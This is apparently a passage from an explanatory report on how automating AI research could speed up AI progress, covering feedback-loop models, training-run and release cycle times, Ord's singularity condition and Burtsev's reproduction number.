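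Suppose the feedback loop through this process starts at twice the strength needed to keep accelerating. After the threefold improvement, it has only just the strength needed, and after the tenfold improvement, little more than a third of it. Someone who measured the loop at the start would correctly conclude that progress was accelerating, but should not expect the acceleration to continue.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, describe another way for the gains to run out. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree, while an agent is a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches. If a share *q* of the apples is within the robot's reach, then

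$$\text{share of apples left} = q\,e^{-(u+v)} + (1-q)\,e^{-u}$$

Here *u* is the effort of people and *v* the effort of agents, each multiplied by the rate at which it finds apples. If *q* is 0.4, agents alone always leave at least 60 per cent of the apples. If people have already picked half, agents can reduce what is left to 30 per cent of the original total. Agents therefore leave fewer apples when they start from good human work, although they also find fewer new ones.

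Once the agents have finished, people pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per hour as before. A new model causes a jump in progress, which then returns to the human rate. The cheapest plan is to use agents first and switch to people when the next dollar would pick more apples if spent on people. If agents find apples within their reach ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and *q* is again 0.4, a company should switch once the agents have picked five sixths of the apples they can reach.

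Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun fits this picture fairly well. Muon, a human discovery, cut training time by 21 per cent, while two of the agents' contributions cut it by about 1 per cent each. When METR let agents work alone, their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied optimisation problem, but running the agent twice would not have added twice as much. An elasticity estimated from the first few dollars spent on agents would therefore be too high for larger budgets.

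The size of the jump should vary across AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find many improvements in prompts and scaffolding, where testing a change takes little compute, and fewer in pretraining, where finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a lot.

They also consider a robot that grows taller by eating the apples, as an AI improves by using its own discoveries. Growth sustains itself if each extra centimetre of height lets the robot reach enough apples to grow by more than another centimetre. If it grows by another 1.2 centimetres, the successive gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on. If it grows by only 0.8, the gains shrink, and the robot never grows more than 5 centimetres in total. The outcome depends on how densely the apples grow at each height, so AI progress could accelerate where easy improvements are plentiful and stop accelerating where they are scarce.

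Later AI models have gotten much further in Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun. This shows that AI is becoming more capable, but not how much of the research is still beyond it. The apple-picking model also leaves out the ways in which AI makes people faster, and an AI that could do all of the research would no longer need people to finish it.

Progress may look smooth even if the model is right, because companies release AI models often and each human discovery can bring more improvements within an agent's reach. We therefore can't tell from a steady upward curve whether progress has made a series of one-off jumps or settled into a lasting faster rate.

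### When several loops run together

A company's software also improves because the company can afford more chips and data. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived that, with many feedback loops operating at once, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

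To write this in symbols, let each *X* be something that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency, training chips or data. The matrix *M* records how strongly the level of each one affects the growth of every other:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{d\log \dot X_i}{d\log X_j}, \qquad \rho(M)>1$$

Here ρ(*M*) is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which gives the combined strength of all the loops. Suppose there are two quantities, software and chips, and a 1 per cent rise in either speeds up its own improvement by 0.7 per cent and the other's by 0.4 per cent. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below one. But if both rise by 1 per cent, each improves 1.1 per cent faster, so the combined strength is 1.1 and both accelerate.

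Cunningham and colleagues apply this to an AI company or a whole economy whose output *Y* pays for training compute *T*, data *D*, experiment compute *E* and inference compute *K*. Let *m* be the percentage by which capability eventually rises when something makes algorithmic research 1 per cent faster, before the extra capability feeds back into research:

$$m=\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}$$

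The condition then has three parts:

$$m\,\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}+\varepsilon_{Y,C}(\varepsilon_{C,D}+\varepsilon_{C,T})+m\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}(\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,E})>1$$

The first part is the software loop, which is about 0.56 on their figures. In the second, better models earn money that buys training compute and data. In the third, that money buys compute for research.

The financial loops would therefore have to supply the remaining 0.44. Training compute alone could do this if each ECI point raised the budget by about 7 per cent. That isn't demanding for a company with fast-growing sales, but the formula assumes that the number of chips a company can buy rises in proportion to its spending, which isn't true when factories are full. There is also little direct evidence of how much each capability gain adds to a company's budget.

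In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. The simulation shows that a little automation in other sectors can add a lot to growth, but it assumes full automation of software research, which no company has reported.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Chip production may have the best odds because a second factory can make as many chips as the first, while a second research team may only repeat the first team's discoveries. But the condition for acceleration doesn't include how long a loop takes, and the chip production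 loop is delayed by the time needed to build factories.

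## How long each loop takes, from scaffolding to new chips

An agent can rewrite its own prompt in seconds, but building a chip factory takes years. Ord calls the time for one pass through a feedback loop its *generation time*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts it at seconds for a better scaffold, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. These estimates are rough, but experiments and release dates now allow better ones for some of the loops.

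In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimated that a pretraining run took about three months and that the gap between frontier models was one to two years. A year later, OpenAI was releasing models weeks apart, though each one still took months to make.

The last column of the table is a judgement, because there are no good measurements of how much AI progress passes through each loop.

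| Loop | Current duration | Source | What sets it | Share of the path to better research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding edit | Hours to a day | Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² experiments | Running enough test tasks | Small: the model stays the same |
| Code optimisation | Hours to days | Karpathy; Google DeepMind | Timing and checking each version | Small: the same calculations run faster |
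| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Roughly one to four months | Inferred from OpenAI's dates | Practice attempts, grading, safety tests | Large for skills that a program can grade |
| New pretraining run | Three months in early 2025, five to eight now if the trend held | Forethought; Epoch AI | Size of the run, number of chips | Largest: general knowledge and ability |
| New chip design | About three years to bulk delivery | Shan and colleagues | Mostly manufacture | Indirect: more computing power |
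| New factory or manufacturing method | Over four years for a factory, decades for a method | TSMC's Arizona dates; Ord | Construction; basic research | Indirect: more or better chips |

### From hours to decades

An agent can write a scaffold edit in seconds, but finding out whether the edit helps takes longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours per round, and AIDE² took a little over a day per improvement. Small gains are especially slow to confirm. If an agent solves half its tasks, telling a five-point improvement from luck takes roughly 1,600 attempts with each version. A company can avoid most of the delay by paying to run the attempts side by side, but the test still lasts as long as its longest task.

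Code optimisation goes at a similar pace. Karpathy's agent, with its five-minute tests, found a useful change about every two and a half hours, while improving an important routine at Google takes days. Engineers can install the faster version without retraining anything if it gives the same answers. But AlphaEvolve's matrix routine cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent, so a quick loop like this can run out of useful improvements long before it produces a much better researcher.

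Manufacturing takes up most of the loop for new chips. OpenAI's Jalapeño took 9 to 16 months to design, depending on where you start counting, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the chips to arrive about two years later. The whole loop therefore takes roughly three years.

New chips then have to outnumber old ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a design that took over the entire market at once would still need about nine months to make up half of the world's AI computing power. (It would need seven on the faster growth estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.)

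A chip factory takes even longer to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI could help plan such a project, but builders would still have to pour the concrete and install the machines.

### Four meanings of cycle time

People can mean at least four things when they talk about the cycle time of AI development:

- the length of a training run
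- the interval between releases
- the delay from a discovery to its use in a trained model
- the delay from researchers' first use of that model to a measurable gain in their research

A full cycle of the feedback loop includes both delays. The training run is part of the delay between discovery and use. The interval between releases is by far the easiest of the four durations to look up, but it is not a stage of the loop.

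### The length of a training run

Epoch AI estimated in 2025, based on 38 models, that training runs for frontier language models had grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If runs lasted three months in March 2025 and kept growing at that rate, they would last about five and a half months by December 2026. Epoch AI's own trend line implies about seven and a half months. Both figures are extrapolations from earlier runs, and companies may have bought more chips instead of training for longer.

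There is also an economic limit. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, but commits it to older chips and an older recipe. If waiting a year multiplies the value of each day of training by *e^g*, a run of *T* years achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

$$T e^{-gT}$$

Starting a training run later lets it use better chips and algorithms but leaves less time before a fixed end date. The best length is *T* = 1/*g* years, where *g* is the continuous yearly rate at which chips and algorithms together improve. Epoch AI assumed that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing for the money. The combined improvement is 4.05 times a year, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best run lasts 8.6 months. If training times keep growing on trend, frontier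 models would reach that limit in about May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from 2025 to 2029.

Faster research shortens the longest training run worth doing. With tenfold algorithmic progress a year, the higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the same formula gives an optimal length of 4.6 months. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later with a better recipe. Epoch AI notes that a company can add newly bought chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for waiting for hardware. Changing the recipe during a run is harder, at least for basic choices such as the network's design.

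### The interval between releases

*Plotting AI model release cadence* counted 13 major releases from Anthropic (one every 3.2 months on average), 11 from OpenAI (one every 3.8 months) and 8 from Google (one every 5.3 months) between the start of 2023 and the second quarter of 2026. The pace was rising at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at Google, although this result depends on which releases count as major.

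The individual release dates show the change more clearly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November, and Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. It announced Mythos Preview two months later (*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro eight months later, in November. OpenAI has had some of the shortest gaps. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) counts six weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and says models increasingly evolve through continuous, incremental updates. GPT-5.6 followed in July and GPT-6 Astra by mid-September.

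Progress looks even faster when measured across the whole industry. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, but the lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. The lead changes this often partly because several companies compete for it. If three companies took turns, each producing a new leader every 21 weeks, the lead would change every seven weeks.

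Frequent releases can also be mistaken for faster progress. Suppose one company gains 14 points on the index in a single yearly release, while another gains the same amount in eight or nine small steps. For most of the year the second company looks well ahead, though both improve at the same rate. Epoch AI checks for this by drawing a straight line between successive record-holders, so that extra releases do not count as faster progress.

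### New models on old bases

A company can release models more often by giving new post-training to a *base model*, the product of an earlier pretraining run. The new model can be much better at coding or mathematics even though the company has not repeated pretraining, the longest step.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* lets us estimate how much this shortened OpenAI's intervals. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 14 months later. In between, OpenAI launched at least four other major models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), so the average gap between launches was under three months. Without the models built on older bases, the gap would have been 14 months, which is within the range Forethought gave in March 2025.

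On this evidence, the shortening at OpenAI up to April 2026 came almost entirely from reusing base models, not from learning to produce a new base every few weeks. Some of the reused bases may have had extra pretraining, since "fully retrained" does not rule out partial retraining. OpenAI may also have trained bases that it never sold. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies train some models they never release. Anthropic and Google rarely disclose which of their releases share a base, so a similar calculation for them would be guesswork.

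The length of the post-training stage is also uncertain. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which both relied heavily on reinforcement learning, came out four months apart, according to the dates in Epoch AI's table. GPT-5.5 came out about a month after its pretraining reportedly ended. Both periods include other work, such as safety testing, and o3's training may have begun before o1's release.

### One improvement on its way to GPT-5.5

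In this example, a researcher at OpenAI finds a better mixture of pretraining data in the autumn of 2025. The discovery and the dates before March are invented, but the last three steps follow what is known about GPT-5.5.

1. On 1 October 2025, the new mixture beats the old one in small models.
2. Over the next 12 weeks, the team tests it on larger models and combines it with other changes.
3. On 24 December, OpenAI starts pretraining, which takes three months.
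4. On 24 March 2026, pretraining ends and the final post-training begins.
5. In early April, OpenAI's researchers start using the model.
6. On 23 April, OpenAI releases it.

The March date comes from a report by The Information, relayed by the business site Enterprise DNA. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the release date. Early April is an inference. Goldman reports that the Bank of New York had been testing the model in the weeks before its release, and OpenAI's own staff probably had it at least that early.

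The improvement takes six months to reach researchers, and pretraining accounts for three of them. The true delay could easily have been longer. Some outside observers think GPT-5.5's pretraining ended well before March and that the company was already doing reinforcement learning by then. If pretraining took five months instead of three, the delay would be eight months.

The delay also depends on when the discovery comes. If the researcher had made it in January, it would have missed the run and waited for the next base model. If new runs start 14 months apart, an improvement that is ready at a random time waits seven months on average for the next one. If pretraining and post-training then take four months, the improvement reaches a released model after 11 months on average, with a range of four to 18. A better post-training method could go into a model on the existing base much sooner.

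A real improvement took a similar time. Muon, a rule for adjusting a network during training, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024. By February 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had adapted it to a model with 16 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the contest model. In July, nine months after Muon appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a further modification of the rule. Muon had the advantage of being public from the start.

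### From first use to faster research

Anthropic decided on 24 February 2026 to let its staff use Mythos Preview, about six weeks before announcing it. A staff poll in March found a fourfold gain, which suggests that a large gain can appear within about a month. But the poll compared Mythos Preview with no AI, so the previous model would have provided some of that gain.

Gains in Anthropic's overall progress take longer to appear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress before then, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. If Claude Code, which Anthropic previewed in February 2025, contributed to the faster progress, the delay was about eight months. This estimate is loose because METR thinks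 factors other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025.

The gain from any one model is hard to detect. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.6 points every six weeks. That six-week gain is smaller than Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for a single model, o3, which is about three points wide. METR's staff needed more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, about fifteen interviews and internal data to judge the company's rate of progress.

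*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that those data included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The data might have settled several of the durations estimated here, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. That would help a good deal, particularly if the reports included the time between finding an improvement and starting the run that uses it.

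The six months in the GPT-5.5 example plus one to eight months of adoption make a cycle of roughly seven to 14 months. A drug can take up to 15 years to reach approval, enough time for about 13 to 26 of these cycles at their present speed. Even a new AI chip takes only three years, a fifth of that time. AI research therefore has a speed advantage over medicine, though its main loop is far slower than the experiments with self-editing agents might suggest.

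### How overlapping projects hide the delay

AI companies can shorten the time between releases by developing several models at once. While one group post-trains a model, another can pretrain its successor and a third can test ideas for the model after that. If a model takes seven months from the first tests to release, and the company releases one every six weeks, it has about five in progress at any time.

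Releasing models more often does not necessarily shorten the delay. If a university admitted a new class every six months instead of every year, it would hold twice as many graduations, but a change to the first-year course would take just as long to reach employers.

The time between model releases can be a misleading measure of research speed, as it is for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the model's lead over Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the METR time horizon, and only two months passed between Opus 4.6's release and Mythos Preview's announcement. But Anthropic approved Mythos Preview for internal use about three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. Unless its pretraining was extraordinarily short, most of the work behind that lead must have happened before Opus 4.6 came out. The jump still matters to users, but it does not mean that Anthropic did eight months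 of research in two.

Overlap also affects which models can help build later ones. In the GPT-5.5 example, researchers chose the data mixture in the autumn of 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. GPT-5.4 came out in March, near the end of pretraining, so it could help with post-training but arrived too late to improve the recipe.

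## How waiting for new models limits acceleration

An improvement to pretraining does not help research until the next model is ready, so a long wait between models limits how many times a year progress can build on itself. One of the oldest calculations of runaway AI progress does not include this wait.

In 1985, the computing power that a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the pace of this progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, computing power per dollar would double every two years instead. He expressed the feedback in two equations, given here with different letters:

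$$\frac{dc}{dt}=s\,x, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt}=k\,c$$

Here *c* is the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, relative to the human community alone. Computing power per dollar is *x*, yearly spending on artificial scientists is *s*, and *k* is set so that *x* doubles every four years when *c* is 1. More scientists make computing cheaper, so each dollar then buys more artificial scientists. If the yearly budget initially buys as many artificial scientists as there are human ones, *c* reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes about 11 years.

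*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a simpler version of the argument, using the same series as Chalmers's speed explosion. Doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test the new computers. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but every later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast.

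They then become 16 times faster every year. After ten years they are more than 500 million times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if each doubling had kept taking two years. The three-month minimum keeps their speed from becoming infinite, but the doublings still end up coming eight times as often as they did at first.

### Using efficiency gains to shorten training

In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought published a rough research note on whether the need to retrain models would stop software progress from accelerating. Leaving retraining aside, he estimated that once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If each round consists of research followed by training, halving the length of the round requires halving the time for both steps.

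Better AI speeds up the research step. Training usually takes as long as before, because companies use more efficient methods to train a more capable model in the same time. But a company could instead train an equally capable model with half the compute, which would take half as long on the same chips. (This assumes that the company can still spread the work across all the chips. If it can't, retraining causes a longer delay.)

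The company can therefore use five doublings to make its AI more capable and a sixth to halve the training time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

In the earlier example with nine months of research and three of training, faster research alone could never bring the time per model below three months. If the company halves both research and training time with each model, the total falls from 12 months to six, then three, then one and a half.

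Retraining slows acceleration most when the feedback is strong. If the pace of progress would otherwise double after one doubling of software, retraining raises that to two doublings, and the acceleration takes twice as long. With the central values from Forethought's other analysis, retraining would only raise the number of doublings needed from 20 to 21.

### Why the simulation gives a longer delay

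Davidson also built a simple simulation, which gave much longer delays. It begins just after a company has spent 100 days training an AI that can do all of the company's research, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025.

In one version, every new algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the other, the AI benefits from new algorithms only if the company keeps training it, which takes half the company's compute. At first, this extra training adds little to the 100 days of training the AI has already had. After 60 days, the training algorithms are four times as efficient, but the AI's total effective training, which gives more weight to compute used with better algorithms, has risen only 1.6-fold.

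The table gives the number of months until the simulated AI becomes infinitely capable. Davidson expects real progress to hit some limit before then, so comparing the columns is more useful than the individual figures.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

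In the middle row, retraining lengthens five months to 16, or to ten if the first run takes 30 days. Both increases are far larger than the 20 per cent from the simple calculation, mainly because the two analyses make different assumptions about how automation arrives.

The simple calculation assumes that AI takes over research gradually and that companies shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so training is already short by the time research is fully automated. The simulation fits a sudden change better, because research there has become ten times as fast but training still takes 100 days.

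Suppose, as a rough example, that a model needs 12 months of research and three of training, and that research then becomes ten times as fast. The total falls from 15 months to 4.2, so models arrive 3.6 times as fast. If the company had already cut training to one month, the total would be 2.2 months and models would arrive nearly seven times as fast as at the start.

Companies don't seem to have been preparing by shortening their training runs. Epoch AI found that runs were getting longer up to 2025, although faster progress should eventually make long runs a poor choice. If runs now take five to eight months, a sudden automation of research would start with longer waits for new models than the 100 days in the simulation.

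However, the simulation leaves out post-training improvements and more efficient ways of running a finished model. Davidson says these might allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch, and OpenAI has built several major models on older bases, which suggests that the omission is large. He therefore concludes only that if training still takes about three months when AI takes over research, the simulated explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless improvements that need no new pretraining turn out to be large.

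### Ord's condition for a singularity

In Davidson's calculation, a company can keep halving its training time. Ten halvings would reduce a three-month run to about two hours, and it is hard to believe that companies could train, test and start using a frontier model that quickly. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) examines what happens if the time around the loop can't keep shrinking.

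In models like Jones's, progress is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up research. Ord points out that real feedback comes in steps. For example, when a microphone stands 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, which is how long it takes to travel back to the microphone. We can usually ignore steps that short, but the steps in AI development may take months.

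The difference can be very large. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows by its square each cycle. In the continuous version, it reaches infinity after exactly one cycle. In the stepped version, it has only doubled by then, and over the next four cycles it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each cycle lasts seven months, all five cycles take almost three years.

Ord's theorem gives the exact condition for a *singularity*, which here just means growth beyond every finite level before some fixed date. Let $T_n$ be the length of the *n*th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ the capability gained in it. A singularity occurs if and only if

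$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\Delta A_n=\infty$$

The left condition means that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and the right one means that their total gain is infinite. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

Shrinking cycle times don't always make a singularity possible. If the *n*th cycle takes 2/*n* years (2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on), the cycle time shrinks toward zero, but the total time grows without limit. If the *n*th cycle takes 2/*n*² years, the total is about 3.3 years and a singularity is possible. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with an early version of this result.

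The gains can shrink, but not too quickly. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on meet the condition, but gains that halve each time, as in Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, don't.

A falling doubling time can be mistaken for a falling cycle time. Suppose that every cycle takes a year and that capability rises 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second and 16-fold in the third. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to six and then three, even though each new AI still takes a year to arrive. Progress accelerates rapidly, but capability can't become infinite by any date as long as every cycle takes a year.

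Ord also shows that a value can become infinite because of the choice of scale. If an AI becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Similarly, an infinite METR time horizon would mean only that an AI was perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the benchmark. It could still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

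### What happens when cycles can't get shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can approach zero, and expects every loop to have some minimum duration, even if AI can shorten it a great deal. This is a judgement about engineering, and the theorem doesn't show whether it is correct.

He describes how progress might then unfold, assuming that each cycle improves AI by the same percentage. While people do the research, growth is exponential. As AI takes over, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once cycles reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually progress levels off as AI approaches some limit on its capability.

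If each cycle brings a 20 per cent improvement, a 12-month cycle gives growth of 20 per cent a year and a three-month cycle gives 107 per cent. The growth rate rises only while the cycle is getting shorter, so someone who fitted a curve to that period would expect the acceleration to continue when it was about to stop.

Once cycles reach their minimum length, progress is exponential if each cycle brings the same percentage gain. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, progress would be linear. If the percentage gain kept rising, the growth rate would rise too, even though cycles were no longer getting shorter.

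Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a case like this. They added a fixed delay *D* to Jones's equation, so that research effort depends on the AI that existed *D* months ago:

$$\dot A(t)\propto A(t-D)^{\lambda}\,A(t)^{1-\beta}$$

Any fixed delay of *D* months, however short, provably removes the singularity. But if the return to research, λ/β, is above one, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* is multiplied by λ/β every *D* months.

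With an illustrative return of 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of software efficiency doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become ten times as efficient would be 100 times as efficient about six months later, 10,000 times after another six, and 100 million times after six more. In the mathematical model without a delay, efficiency reaches infinity in less than 17 months.

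The proof doesn't cover systems in which some gains, such as faster code and better scaffolding, reach AI researchers within hours. If these quick gains could sustain acceleration alone, a delay in pretraining would not prevent a singularity in a mathematical model that included them. But the experiments with self-editing agents suggest that gains from scaffolding run out long before they could sustain acceleration.

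### Tenfold progress without a singularity

Whether a process has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast progress is in practice, as two of Ord's examples show if his time unit is a year. In one, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability *A* by 2 to the power *A*. This process has no singularity, but if *A* starts at 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years. In the other, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This process reaches a singularity after about a century, but *A* gains only about 14 in the first 13 years.

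Ord warns about a much simpler change, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and nothing else changes. A year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate. That could be dangerous even though the curve would have the same shape, only compressed. Ord said in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, which is compatible with a tenfold speed-up.

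Solomonoff was also more concerned with how fast progress would be than with whether it would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He expected the scientific community, including its artificial members, to grow at least a hundredfold, and compared the effect to receiving a century of advances, from relativity to large computers, in one year.

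If cycles have a minimum length, tenfold faster progress may require larger gains per cycle. Suppose a cycle takes ten months today. Shortening it to one month would make progress ten times as fast if each cycle still brought the same gain. If cycles can't be shorter than three months, each one has to bring at least three times today's gain to reach the same speed.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Progress ten times as fast would mean 140 points a year, or 35 every three months, which is more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ord worries that larger jumps between releases would give society less chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived. A long wait for each model could make that problem worse, because more research would accumulate before anyone used the result.

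### Burtsev's limit on growth

None of this says how quickly one particular improvement multiplies as it passes through successive models. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures this with a *reproduction number*, much as epidemiologists count how many people each patient infects:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would speed up later research if the whole gain survived testing, training and adoption. The share that does survive is χ, and σ measures how much harder the same gain makes further progress.

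Suppose a gain would speed up research by 6 per cent, but only half of that speed-up survives, and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 3 divided by 2, or 1.5, so the gain grows with each new generation. If only 22 per cent of the speed-up survived, as in the earlier illustration of how losses multiply, the number would be 0.66 and the gain would fade.

The threshold of one closely resembles the elasticity condition of Cunningham and colleagues. The delay doesn't appear in it. Waiting longer for new models doesn't by itself change whether improvements multiply, but it does limit how quickly they can. If τ is the delay in years, the growth rate of an extra improvement always stays below

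$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

With a reproduction number of 1.5, each round multiplies the improvement by at most 1.5. A six-month wait for a new model allows two rounds a year, so the improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, a continuous growth rate of about 0.81 per year. A three-month wait allows four rounds a year and at most about fivefold growth, a rate of about 1.62.

Research has to be very fast for growth to get close to this limit. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.5, the delay is six months, and progress is fast enough that rising difficulty alone would cut research productivity by 63 per cent a year. Burtsev's equation then gives a growth rate of about 0.29. Progress ten times as fast raises the growth rate to 0.68, but even faster progress could not take it past 0.81. Halving the delay when the rate is 0.68 would raise the rate to about 1.18. A company with very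 fast research therefore gains more from getting new models to its researchers sooner than from speeding up the research again.

Burtsev assumes a half-year delay, but release dates and adoption suggest seven to 14 months. With the same reproduction number, an extra improvement could grow at most 2-fold a year if the delay is seven months, and at most 1.4-fold if it is 14 months.

The limit applies only to the effect of an extra improvement. Total capability can rise faster if people and chips are already producing rapid progress, even when the reproduction number is below one. A steep capability curve alone therefore doesn't show whether AI's improvements are multiplying.

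A reproduction number above one may not last. Burtsev assumes that the current approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets much harder near it, which eventually pushes the number below one. A new kind of model could move that limit and start another period of amplification.

Burtsev's simulations place artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit of the current approach and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way there. Going from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with moderate feedback and less than half a year with the strongest feedback.

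That last interval is shorter than the six-month delay, which is possible because improvements made before AGI are still reaching researchers while AI advances towards superintelligence. So a six-month delay doesn't guarantee six months' warning. These durations are not forecasts, though, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different outcomes, and nobody has measured them.

The reproduction number can also be higher for a whole industry than for any company in it. Suppose two similar companies each have a number of 0.8 from their own work, and improvements shared between them add 0.5 to each. Neither could amplify its improvements alone, but together they have a number of 1.3. Sharing also takes time, such as the nine months between Muon's appearance and the release of Kimi K2.

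### Where the models agree and differ

Davidson, Ord and Burtsev all find that progress can accelerate despite the wait for new models, and that the wait increasingly limits further acceleration once research becomes very fast. Their results are more compatible than they look, partly because Ord's theorem concerns infinite growth, while Burtsev's threshold concerns whether small improvements multiply.

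Davidson, Ord and Burtsev differ most over how far the wait can shrink. Davidson sets no minimum. In his simple calculation, companies keep using efficiency gains to shorten training, and in his simulation they retrain the AI continuously. Ord expects the wait to reach some minimum, and Burtsev keeps the delay fixed within each simulation. Davidson's assumption would be reasonable for quite a long time if companies could cut training from months to days, but Ord's minimum would start to matter much sooner if a safety test or management decision always took a month.

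Davidson, Ord and Burtsev also make different assumptions about later improvements. Davidson assumes they get harder to find at a steady rate, with no final limit. In his account of the phases, Ord assumes each cycle brings the same percentage gain until AI nears its limit. Burtsev assumes the difficulty rises ever more steeply as the current approach is exhausted, so amplification can end even if new models arrive as quickly as before.

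Shortening training runs may also be harder than Davidson's simple calculation suggests, because the chips that retrain a model can't test new ideas at the same time. In his simulation, retraining takes half of the company's compute.

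## Whether computing power and data limit automated AI research

Even a company that never had to retrain its AI researchers would have to test their ideas. A training experiment takes a certain number of chips for a certain number of hours, however clever its designer is. On this view, running these experiments limits AI research much as growing cells or treating patients limits biology.

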